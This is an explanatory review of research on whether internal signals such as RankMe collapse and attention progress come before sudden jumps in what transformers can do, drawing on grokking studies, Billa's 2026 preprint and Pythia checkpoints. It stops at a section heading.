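# Do early signs of sudden learning persist in larger models when the task stays hard?

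## What a precursor of sudden learning is and how it is measured

A precursor of sudden learning is a measurable change inside a neural network that comes before the network can do a task. A network can perform near chance for thousands of rounds of training and then, within a short period, start getting almost everything right, with little warning in its test scores. If precursors occur in large models as well as small ones, developers could use them to detect an ability before it shows up in behaviour.

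### Grokking, with one example

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes a loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs were) and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can later examine the network as it was at a given step. Between input and output, each layer of the network turns the input into long lists of numbers called hidden states, and most precursors are changes in these states.

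Addition modulo 113 is a good test case. It works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on the others, as it would if it had memorized the answers. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%.

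Grokking is generalization to new examples long after the network has fitted the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. In their most extreme case, division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but accuracy on held-out examples took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

Abrupt learning is a broader term than grokking. It covers any long plateau in loss or accuracy followed by rapid improvement, whether or not the network memorized anything first. It can therefore happen without grokking. For example, when Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough of the addition table, the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared, and both fell sharply together some way into training.

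### Sudden over steps and sudden over sizes

People also speak of sudden jumps when they compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at every size until 13 billion parameters, where performance jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

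Each point on such a curve is a separate, finished model. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not develop from a smaller one, so the smaller models on the curve are not earlier stages of its training. A precursor is an early signal within the steps of a single training run. To test whether precursors persist in larger models, one looks for one during a run, then trains a larger network and looks again.

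### Coming earlier, predicting and causing

To tell whether a change came before an ability, we need to define when the ability began. The preprint most directly relevant to the question is *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026). It defines capability acquisition as the first training step at which accuracy is at least 50% and stays there for three consecutive checkpoints. The 50% cut-off is a practical choice, and the three-checkpoint rule screens out brief chance rises in accuracy. For language models, Billa instead uses a criterion based on the probability of the right answer, because accuracy is not always well defined on the benchmarks used.

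The precursor gap is the number of steps between the internal change and the acquisition. If a network's hidden states go through a characteristic change at step 600 and its accuracy passes 50% for good at step 5,000, the gap is 4,400 steps. The precursor rate is the share of task and model combinations in which the internal change comes first. If it comes first in nine of twelve combinations, the rate is 75%.

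A signal can have a high precursor rate and still be useless as a warning. Most training runs begin with a warm-up of perhaps 1,000 steps, during which the size of the parameter updates grows to its full value. The end of warm-up comes before every ability the network gains after step 1,000, so its precursor rate on late-learned tasks is 100%. But it comes at the same point whether or not the network ever learns multiplication. To predict learning, a signal must differ between tasks the network will learn and tasks it won't, or between those it will learn soon and those it will learn late, and someone must be able to read it without already knowing the outcome. To show that the internal change causes the ability, researchers must intervene by altering the internal feature and checking whether the ability comes sooner, later or not at all.

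In their grokking study, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that their network uses for addition modulo 113. The network turns each number a into several angles, 2πka/113, one for each frequency k. In the main run, the frequencies that mattered were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For every candidate answer c, the network computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113 at each frequency. This cosine is at its maximum when c is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. At wrong answers, the waves of different frequencies partly cancel.

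Knowing this, they could define progress measures, quantities that improve smoothly while the test score stays flat. "Restricted loss" is the loss when one keeps only the five key frequencies in the network's output. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when one removes just those five. Training then fell into three phases:

- Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs, here also one step), the network memorized the pairs and made no use of the key frequencies.
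- Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The circular procedure was taking over from the memorized table, though test loss had not moved.
- Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay (a steady pull of all parameters towards zero) stripped out what remained of the table, and test loss suddenly dropped.

So the internal change came thousands of steps before the visible one. There is also causal evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the finished network raised its loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, the networks did not grok. Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no general way to predict when the transition will come. Their measures explain a transition very well after the fact, but they depend on knowing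 which frequencies the final network uses, and one learns that by examining the final network.

### RankMe

The measures for modular addition took a great deal of manual work and apply only to that task. Finding a precursor in larger models requires a cruder measure that works on any network. The main candidate is RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states effectively uses. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *RankMe* to judge image models without labelled data, using a formula from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli.

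Take a few hundred examples of a task, run them through the network, and stack the resulting hidden states as the rows of a matrix H. The singular values of H, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each by their sum, so that the results add up to 1, and compute

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{RankMe}(H) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

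The exponent is the entropy of the normalized values, which is large when the values are similar and small when one is much larger than the rest.

With four equal singular values, each p is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and RankMe is exactly 4. If the normalized values are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.94 and RankMe to about 2.56. The ordinary rank of the matrix, which only counts the singular values above zero, is 4 in both cases. If all the hidden states lay along a single line, only one singular value would be above zero and RankMe would be 1.

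An early fall of this kind is common and is called representation collapse. Soon after training starts, the hidden states drop into a few dimensions or nearly parallel directions, and later they spread out again. The lowest RankMe value during that early period is the collapse floor. Billa measures RankMe on the last layer's hidden states, separately for each task, and treats the step at which it reaches this floor as the time of the internal change when judging whether that change comes early or late.

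RankMe measures how many directions the hidden states use, but not what those directions encode, so a change in it shows that the hidden states have reorganized without showing what the network is learning. Garrido and colleagues warn against using it to compare anything other than runs of the same method, since rank is only one of the things that affect performance. The name also covers two different calculations. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values of the centred data. Squaring gives the largest value more weight. Normalized singular values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.56 in the original version and about 1.33 in this one. The two versions may rise and fall together, but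 their values, such as a minimum of 2, can't be compared directly between papers.

### Probes, the local learning coefficient and curvature

Researchers in this literature also often use three other instruments. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's hidden states to test whether they contain a given piece of information, such as the answer to a sum. If the probe succeeds at a checkpoint where the network still answers wrongly, the hidden states contain the information in a linearly readable form, though the network may not be using it. The probe may also have learned part of the task itself. Billa notes that on a task like comparing two numbers, a probe can score well even on a network with random parameters.

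The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs. It measures the effective complexity of the network's current solution, and it is low when the parameters can change a lot with little increase in loss. To estimate it, researchers let the parameters drift randomly near their current values and measure the average rise in loss.

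Hessian curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the parameters change. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of parameters, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction. When this value is high, a small move in that direction changes the slope of the loss a lot.

### When the jump comes from the yardstick

All of this assumes that the jump in behaviour is real. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that, for a fixed set of model outputs, whether a jump appears across model sizes depends on the metric the researcher picks.

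Suppose a model writes a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, whole-answer accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden gain when only complete answers are scored. The log-probability of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) rises from −3.5 to −1.8 to −0.5, with most of the gain coming while accuracy is still low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example of a similar effect from pass marks, in which a score that grows steadily with the logarithm of model size becomes a jump from 0 to 1 when one reports only whether it exceeds a threshold.

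Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved at small model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. They thought the lack of partial credit was an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. Later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and found a tipping point even in the probability of the correct choice, once the model's overall pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks on addition from different random starting points and scored them with a continuous error measure, and the results still fell into separate clusters. The choice of metric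 can therefore create a jump, but it does not explain every reported jump.

The argument also applies to training steps. In Billa's small models, log-probability passes the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passes 50%. Accuracy is typically still between 0 and 15% at that point, so Billa dates acquisition by accuracy, because a model that is wrong nine times in ten cannot do the task. That is fair, but it means that part of any precursor's lead over acquisition comes from accuracy rising late. Log-probability is also an early signal that anyone can read off the model's output, so an internal measure has to offer something that log-probability does not.

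### The Pythia checkpoints

Most language models are released without checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. This research relies on an exception, Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, then again on a copy of the text with near-duplicates removed. They released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models: the untrained network at step 0, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

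This schedule has closely spaced checkpoints at the very beginning of training, when representation collapse happens, but only one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onwards. After that point, an internal change and a change in behaviour 700 steps apart can fall between the same two checkpoints and look simultaneous. A rule of three consecutive checkpoints spans 2,000 steps there, compared with 200 in the early training of Billa's small models. An ability that first appears at step 142,000 or later cannot satisfy the rule because the run ends too soon.

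The amount of data in a training step also varies between studies. One Pythia step processes about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while one step in Billa's small models processes 64 short problems. A precursor gap of 5,000 steps therefore covers over 10 billion tokens in Pythia but 320,000 problems in Billa's models. A Pythia model also goes through its text only once, or about one and a half times on the version without duplicates, whereas the grokking network of Nanda and colleagues went over the same few thousand pairs 40,000 times. A signal tied to the slow replacement of a memorized table has no obvious counterpart in a model that trains on most of its text only once.

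### The question and the competing answers

Billa argues that the early signs of sudden learning found in small networks persist in larger ones as long as the task stays hard relative to the model's capacity, and vanish when it is easy. Three-digit addition, for example, may be hard for a network with 400,000 parameters and trivial for one with billions. Other researchers look for the signal in attention patterns, the weights with which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its input, and hold that the moment of learning depends partly on chance. Researchers on grokking have proposed their own geometric warning signals, in settings where memorization comes first. Sceptics argue that an early collapse happens in almost every run, whatever the network goes on to learn, and that it precedes the hard abilities only because it happens early in training, as the end of warm-up does.

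## The case that precursors persist while the task stays hard for the model

The argument for persistence rests on timing. In Billa's experiments, a network's hidden states collapse into few dimensions and spread out again very early in training, at roughly the same point for every task and every size of network. The time the network then takes to learn each task varies, so the internal change comes well before the behaviour when learning takes thousands more steps, but not when the network learns the task at once.

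Jayadev Billa, the preprint's only author, has no institutional affiliation and previously worked at USC's Information Sciences Institute, Yahoo, Nuance and BBN. The April 2026 revision departs from the first version, which reported a negative result on language models. No journal or conference appears to have published the preprint, and no other group appears to have replicated it. A replication would need little compute, since the first version's experiments took about 209 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

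### Six networks and eight tasks

Billa trained six transformers, ranging from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The tasks are copying, reversing, and sorting a string of digits; comparing two numbers; finding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s (parity); addition; multiplication; and modular arithmetic, which here means finding the remainder after division by a small prime. Each task has three levels of difficulty. For multiplication, the levels are one digit times one digit, one digit times two digits, and two digits times two digits. This gives 144 combinations of task, level, and transformer.

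There is a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps. At each one, the network answered 1,000 problems of every task and level, which shows when it learned something to within about 100 steps. The largest network is about the size of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which allows some comparison with real language models.

The networks learned the task in 142 of the 144 combinations. Both exceptions involved the hardest multiplication task. The smallest network never reached 50% accuracy on it in 100,000 steps. Billa ran short of computing power and stopped training the largest network at step 18,000, well before the 43,000 to 56,000 steps needed by the networks that learned it.

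The table gives the acquisition step for one easy task and one hard task, both at the middle level.

| Parameters | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Multiplying one digit by two digits | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

The largest network learns this multiplication task in half as many steps as the smallest, but still needs more than eight times as many steps as it does for copying. Larger language models also acquire an ability earlier on average, though the timing varies from run to run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports this pattern across ten Pythia training runs at each size, started from different random parameters.

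Billa labels copying, reversing, comparing, parity and sorting as easy, and addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard, based on when the networks learned each task relative to the early collapse. The labels stay the same at every network size, even though tasks get easier as networks grow.

The 50% mark is a poor threshold for some of these tasks. Parity has only two possible answers, so a network that has merely learned to write "odd" or "even" will score about 50% by guessing. This may be why parity's acquisition steps are so erratic. The 7.4-million-parameter network passes the mark at step 3,700 and the 85-million one at step 600. The 25-million one passed it at step 100 in the preprint's first version and at step 2,500 in the revision. Comparing two-digit numbers has almost the same problem, because always answering "less" is right just under half the time. Copying, reversing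 and sorting are better evidence of how the networks learn easy tasks.

The smallest network may have memorized much of one hard task, multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit one. There are only about 900 such problems. Each training step contains 64 problems spread evenly over 24 combinations of task and level, so by step 6,900 the network had seen about 18,000 of these multiplications, or each one roughly 20 times. Copying five digits, by contrast, has 100,000 possible inputs, and the networks learned it after seeing fewer than 2,000 of them, so they must have found the rule. "Hard" in this experiment means slow to learn, and a network that learns a hard task hasn't necessarily discovered a difficult procedure.

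### How the gap forms

Before training, a network's parameters are random and its hidden states spread over many directions. In the runs from Billa's first version, RankMe on modular arithmetic started at roughly five to ten times its lowest value. RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task, in every layer and at all six model sizes.

After that, the hidden states spread out again, and the network starts to answer correctly only after this recovery. In the first version's runs, RankMe on addition recovered from a floor of about 4 to between 8 and 12 before accuracy passed 50%. On multiplication it rose from a floor of about 5 to more than 15. Billa also reports that linear probes can read correct answers off the hidden states before the network can produce them, which would mean the reorganization is related to the task.

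The collapse comes at nearly the same time everywhere, so the length of the gap depends almost entirely on when the network learns the task. If the collapse is over by step 1,000, the gap on one-digit by two-digit multiplication is at least 5,900 steps for the smallest network and at least 2,400 for the largest. The gap shrinks with size because the larger network learns sooner. Copying has no gap because all six networks learn it between steps 400 and 700, while the collapse is still under way.

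Failing to find precursors in a large model does not prove that large models learn differently, because the researcher may have tried only tasks that were easy for the model. If the argument is right, a task that a model learns slowly should show a gap, whatever the model's size.

The best test would follow a single task as it goes from hard to easy in larger networks. The preprint has some evidence of this kind. In the first version, the smallest network learned to multiply single digits at step 1,400 and the 85-million-parameter one at step 600, within the collapse. Three of the five easy tasks also showed a precursor in the two smallest networks, and none did in the three larger ones. At the middle level, however, no hard task in the revised experiment becomes easy. Addition comes closest, at step 2,600 in the largest network. The experiment therefore shows how easy and hard tasks differ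 much better than it shows a hard task becoming easy.

Billa reports a precursor rate of 100% for the hard tasks. RankMe came first in all 54 cases, which cover addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication at the middle level, in six sizes of network, with three random starting points for each size. But another table in the same preprint, based on a different count, gives 89% for the networks with 25 million and 85 million parameters, so whether the rate is 100% at every scale depends on how the cases are counted.

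The 54 cases are also not independent trials. They come from 18 training runs, and in each run one network learned all three tasks side by side. Billa treats the whole experiment as about 48 independent observations, one for each task at each size, and 18 of those come from the hard tasks. A high rate is also expected partly because of the definition of a hard task, which is one the network learns late.

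The precursor rate also depends on the accuracy required to count a task as learned. In the first version, which pooled easy and hard tasks at the highest difficulty level, Billa found that raising this threshold from 50% to 70% increased the rate from 71% to 100% in the smallest network and from 38% to 62% in the 25-million-parameter one. A higher threshold is reached later in training, so the hidden states have more time to collapse and recover first.

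### What the collapse looks like from task to task

Billa finds that the lowest point of the collapse differs between tasks. If it were the same for every task, it would be hard to see the collapse as a sign of anything in particular. On modular arithmetic, RankMe falls to about 2.0 at every model size across a 370-fold range of parameter counts, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.16. On multiplication, the lowest point rises as the model grows, and the coefficient is 0.35.

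Billa suggests the floor reflects the smallest number of dimensions the task requires. Remainders fit this idea well because they can be arranged in a circle, which needs only two dimensions. Multiplication has no such compact arrangement, so a larger network might keep more dimensions in use even at its most compressed.

The constant floor is a real finding, but this explanation of it is shaky. Billa links the value of 2.0 to the grokking study by Nanda and colleagues, as though they had found that two Fourier components were enough. But the network in that study learned a different task, modular addition, and its five frequencies take up ten directions because each has a sine and a cosine. RankMe also reaches its floor thousands of steps before Billa's network can do modular arithmetic at the middle level, so the network has not yet solved the task when the floor appears. In the first version,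 Billa proposed testing whether the floor stays near 2.0 in models with billions of parameters, which would help. If it doesn't, the constancy is a property of small networks and not of modular arithmetic.

The collapse is also greatest in layers near the output and smallest in layers near the input, in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa tested. In the first version's results for modular arithmetic, RankMe at the low point was 8.2 in the first layer of a four-layer network and 1.7 in the last. In an eight-layer network, it was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

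This reverses a common picture in which a network first learns simple features near the input and then builds complex ones on them. Billa's explanation is that the loss depends directly on the last layer's output, so the layers closest to the output receive the strongest corrections. The general form of the outputs would settle first, and the earlier layers would then adjust to support them.

To test whether this early settling helps cause later learning, Billa froze one layer's parameters for the first 1,000 steps in an experiment reported in the first version. In the two-layer network, freezing the layer nearer the output delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the other layer brought it forward to step 11,500. Both changes fit the explanation. But freezing the output-side layer barely affected modular arithmetic, which moved from step 16,000 to 16,500,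 and it let the network learn the hardest multiplication task, which it otherwise never learned. In a six-layer network, freezing either the first or the last layer made addition come sooner. Billa calls the evidence suggestive but not definitive, but even "suggestive" seems too strong when tasks other than addition are considered.

### RankMe against four other measures

Billa compared RankMe with four other ways to look for a precursor: the local learning coefficient, Hessian curvature, gradient effective rank and gradient covariance rank. The last two use gradients. The gradient for an example is the list of small parameter changes that would alter the loss on that example fastest. Gradient effective rank applies an entropy formula like RankMe's to the gradients of 200 examples, and a low value means that the gradients point in similar directions. Gradient covariance rank does much the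 same for batches of examples.

The precursor rates for the last four measures come from the smallest network.

| Measure | Time per checkpoint, smallest network | Does it change before acquisition? |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | about 1 second | Yes, for all hard tasks at the middle level, in six sizes of network |
| Hessian top eigenvalue, per task | about 1 second | 100% precursor rate, but noisy |
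| Gradient covariance rank, per task | about 6 seconds | 100% precursor rate, but noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | about 85 seconds | 38% precursor rate; usually changes too late |
| Local learning coefficient | about 11 seconds | No discrete event before acquisition |

Billa concludes that RankMe is the only reliable precursor. It has the same precursor rate as two other measures in the smallest network, but Billa ranks it higher because its signal is cleaner. RankMe is also the only measure that Billa computed at all six sizes, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the others would do in larger networks.

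The precursor rate also depends on how a measure is computed. In the first version, Billa calculated curvature on the loss for all the data together, and its precursor rate was 17%. In the revision, Billa calculated it separately for each task, and the rate was 100%. One likely reason is that a network learning eight tasks at once may change quickly on one and hardly at all on another, which an overall average would hide. Gradient covariance was at a disadvantage because Billa, to save time, used only the first 50,000 parameters. These lie mostly at the input end of the network, but the collapse is strongest at the output end.

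Other researchers have used the local learning coefficient to mark stages of training. Unlike RankMe, which has a lowest point that can be dated, the coefficient had no turning point before the behaviour appeared. In the first version, it changed at the same time as accuracy in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and later than accuracy in the other one. According to Billa, the network reorganizes its hidden states first, and the shape of the loss around its parameters changes only once this reorganization has gone far enough to affect the outputs.

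Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did find discrete events in the coefficient. They trained a small language model, with about 3 million parameters, on ordinary text. They then smoothed the coefficient's curve and used its plateaus, the points where it briefly stops rising or falling, to divide training into five stages. An earlier version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), reports that the coefficient rose 26.4 by step 900 and another 22.5 by step 6,500. It then fell 1.57 by step 8,500, rose 8.62 by step 17,000 and rose another 1.77 by the end of training at step 50,000.

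Four of the five stages match a recognizable change in the model. In the first stage it learned to predict each token from the one before, and in the second it learned common short sequences. In the third it developed attention heads (parts of the network that draw information from earlier in the text) that look at the previous token. In the fourth it developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. At that point the model became noticeably better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change that matched the fifth stage.

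So the coefficient can show discrete events, despite Billa's result. In both studies, its main changes coincide with changes in behaviour. The closest thing to an early signal in the language model is the small fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500, just before the stage in which in-context learning appears. Hoogland and colleagues do not present it as a warning, and they leave the question of whether such changes cause anything to future work.

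They also offer a possible reason the studies differ. They expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the coefficient enough to produce a plateau. Learning to sort five digits, in a network learning seven other tasks at the same time, may be too small a change.

Their second experiment complicates the idea that collapse comes before learning. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to work out a linear relationship from examples in its input. It learned to do this between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Near the end of that period, its embeddings (the vectors that represent each input) began to lose dimensions, and in the later stages many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. RankMe does not directly measure these changes in the parameters, but they show that a network can also collapse in some respect after it has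 learned the task. A fall in dimensions is therefore not by itself a sign that the network is about to learn something new.

### The test on Pythia

The small networks were trained only on the tasks Billa tested them on. Language models pick up abilities while training on ordinary text, which makes them a much tougher test of whether precursors persist. Billa examined three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, all from the series trained on text without near-duplicates. The analysis covers all 154 checkpoints for the two smaller models and 72 checkpoints, spread over the whole run, for the largest.

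Billa first tried seven sets of examples, covering subject-verb agreement, word analogies, simple arithmetic, learning new labels from a few examples, factual recall, one-step deductions ("All dogs are animals. Rex is a dog.") and ordinary text. Some are very small, with 16 examples for new labels and 26 for deductions. RankMe collapsed early and recovered on these sets, as it had in the small networks, but none showed a precursor gap. Billa thinks all seven are easy for the models, which learn them too quickly for a gap to form.

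The models did resemble one another internally. At 71 of the 72 checkpoints, the correlation between RankMe values in the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models was above 0.92. If this is a rank correlation across the seven sets, as it appears to be, the two models put the sets in nearly the same order, with at most two swaps between neighbours. Billa infers that a small, cheap model can serve as a guide to the internal changes in a large one. The correlation is good evidence that the two models use more dimensions for the same kinds of text. It doesn't show when the large model will gain an ability, and Billa accepts that RankMe cannot predict the order in which abilities will emerge.

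The positive evidence comes from one further task, logical deduction, on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy is 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000, and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe on the same task is lowest at step 32 and has recovered by step 1,000.

Billa reports a precursor gap of about 49,000 steps, which matches the distance between RankMe's recovery at step 1,000 and the 24% accuracy at step 50,000. The gap is about a third of the whole run, or roughly 100 billion tokens.

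The rules for where this interval starts and ends differ from those for the small networks, where Billa counts from the lowest point of RankMe to sustained 50% accuracy. The choice of starting point makes little difference, but the choice of end point nearly triples the gap.

| Gap measured from | To 24% accuracy (step 50,000) | To 50% accuracy (step 143,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RankMe (step 32) | 49,968 steps | 142,968 steps |
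| Recovery of RankMe (step 1,000) | 49,000 steps | 142,000 steps |

The full rule requires three consecutive checkpoints, and the model reaches 50% only at its last one, so by that rule it never acquires logical deduction and there is no gap to report. If we instead date the ability from the model's first correct answers, which came somewhere between steps 10,000 and 50,000, the gap from recovery could be as short as 9,000 steps. On any of these choices, RankMe collapses and recovers before accuracy improves. It does so within the first 0.7% of training, so the length of the gap depends on the accuracy mark one chooses.

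Billa's stated criterion for the Pythia benchmarks is log-probability, which moves earlier than accuracy, but the 49,000-step gap is calculated from accuracies. Some of the contrast between the seven easy sets and the hard task could therefore also come from the change of metric.

A second model that learned logical deduction would help a great deal, especially since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* shows that the time at which Pythia models gain an ability varies between runs. The 410-million-parameter model does not provide one. Its accuracy peaks at 28% and later falls to 4%, so by the 50% standard it never learns the task and has no gap to measure. But its peak is higher than the 24% at which Billa's reported gap ends for the larger model. If 24% counts as learning the task, then the 410-million-parameter model learned logical deduction and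 later lost it.

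## The case that the signal lies in attention patterns and that timing is partly random

RankMe does not show what a network is learning, as Billa accepts. On a rival view, a useful precursor has to track the mechanism a task needs, and in a transformer much of that mechanism is attention. To add two digits, for example, the network has to attend to those digits and ignore the other tokens in its input. It could get steadily better at this without any telling change in the total number of dimensions it uses.

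There is good evidence that in small networks attention improves before accuracy jumps and controls when the jump comes. The evidence is weaker for language models, where attention and behaviour change at about the same time, as far as the saved checkpoints can show. That time varies a lot between runs of the same model.

### A task with a known attention pattern

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained very small transformers on tasks whose correct attention pattern they knew in advance. In their main task, the moving-window sum, the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and then writes 16 numbers of its own. The first is a copy of the first input. Each later one is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17:

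$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2.$$

If the input begins 5, 9, 14, the output should begin 5, 14, 6, because 9 + 14 is 23, which is 6 more than 17.

The network has one layer and one attention head. It trains on 256 new sequences at each step, so it cannot memorize the answers, and its training and test losses are nearly equal. The loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly. During the plateau, the network gets the first output right, which only requires copying, but does badly on the rest.

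To write each output, the network needs only one or two of the inputs. Let Ω be the set of all pairs (i, j) in which position j holds an input needed for output i, and let A with subscripts i and j be the attention that output i gives to position j. The attention progress measure is the share of all attention that goes to the right places:

$$\mathrm{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}.$$

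The formula uses absolute values because this network has linear attention, a simplified form in which scores can be negative. If the scores on the two relevant inputs are 0.3 and −0.1, and the absolute scores on everything else add up to 0.6, the measure is 0.4. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would get under 0.1 on this measure.

During training the measure rises from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than accuracy does. Between steps 50 and 150 attention progress climbs noticeably while the loss barely falls, so the measure counts as a precursor here. Unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, it does not depend on examining the finished network, because the task fixes Ω before training begins. However, it leads by only about 100 steps, whereas Billa's collapse precedes the learning of hard tasks by thousands of steps.

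The hidden states of these networks collapse too. Within about 50 steps, the states at different output positions (apart from the first) become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 would mean they all point in the same direction). The outputs become repetitive at the same time, and about 80% of the numbers the network writes are the same as the next one. As attention improves, the hidden states spread out again and the repetition fades.

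Gopalani and Hu traced the collapse to the attention layer. The states at different positions are still distinct just before that layer and almost parallel just after it. One would expect this if the attention head mixes its inputs in much the same way for every position until it learns which inputs matter. On this account, the slow learning of attention causes the collapse that RankMe detects.

Accuracy can jump suddenly even when progress of this kind is gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly take on the same function. The heads' contributions largely add up, and the sharp change appears only in the total.

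### Changing attention changes the plateau

Attention progress could come first and still be a by-product of something else, so Gopalani and Hu intervened on it. In one group of runs, they multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant, which pushed the network towards the right pattern or away from it. In another, they copied some parts of a fully trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch.

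| Intervention | Plateau | Collapse of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Cosine similarity peaks at about 0.95 |
| Multiply correct scores by 10 from the start | Shorter | Peaks at about 0.6, very briefly |
| Multiply correct scores by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Much longer | Lasts much longer |
| Freeze the embeddings and the weights that set the attention pattern at their final values | None | Peaks at about 0.45 |
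| Freeze the embeddings and all attention weights at their final values | None, and slightly faster learning | Peaks at about 0.15 |
| Freeze only the feed-forward layer, or only the embeddings and output layer, at their final values | Still long | Still severe |

Gopalani and Hu also tried multiplying the correct scores by 10 starting at step 25, 50 or 75. The hidden states spread out at once, and the network learned the task sooner.

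These results are much cleaner than those of Billa's freezing experiment, in which the effect changed from task to task. They are strong evidence that attention is the slow part of learning this task. They are weaker evidence that attention progress can forecast the jump, because multiplying the correct scores by 10 gives the network a large part of the solution. Testing the forecast would require checking whether unmodified runs with faster early progress also learn the task sooner. Gopalani and Hu do not report that comparison.

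It is also unclear how much the 100-step lead depends on linear attention. Language models normally use softmax attention, which makes the attention weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Gopalani and Hu found the same collapse and repetition with softmax, but a longer plateau. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how a single head learns to copy, finds that the attention pattern forms in several stages and that linear and softmax attention behave differently.

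### What the tests on Pythia and OLMo covered

Gopalani and Hu also examined language models, but they tested only for collapse and repetition. They used early checkpoints of four Pythia models (14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters) to generate eight tokens in reply to each of 100 science questions. At the start of training, the average cosine similarity in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few steps it rose above 0.9 in all four models. Many replies repeated a single token, such as a line break.

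OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed a similar pattern. Cosine similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600.

They did not measure attention progress in either family. That measure needs a known set of correct positions, which ordinary text lacks. They also did not compare when the collapse happened with when a model gained any ability. Their results support Billa's finding that early collapse also happens in large models, here up to 7 billion parameters, but do not show whether the attention signal persists in large models.

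### Ten Pythia runs at each size

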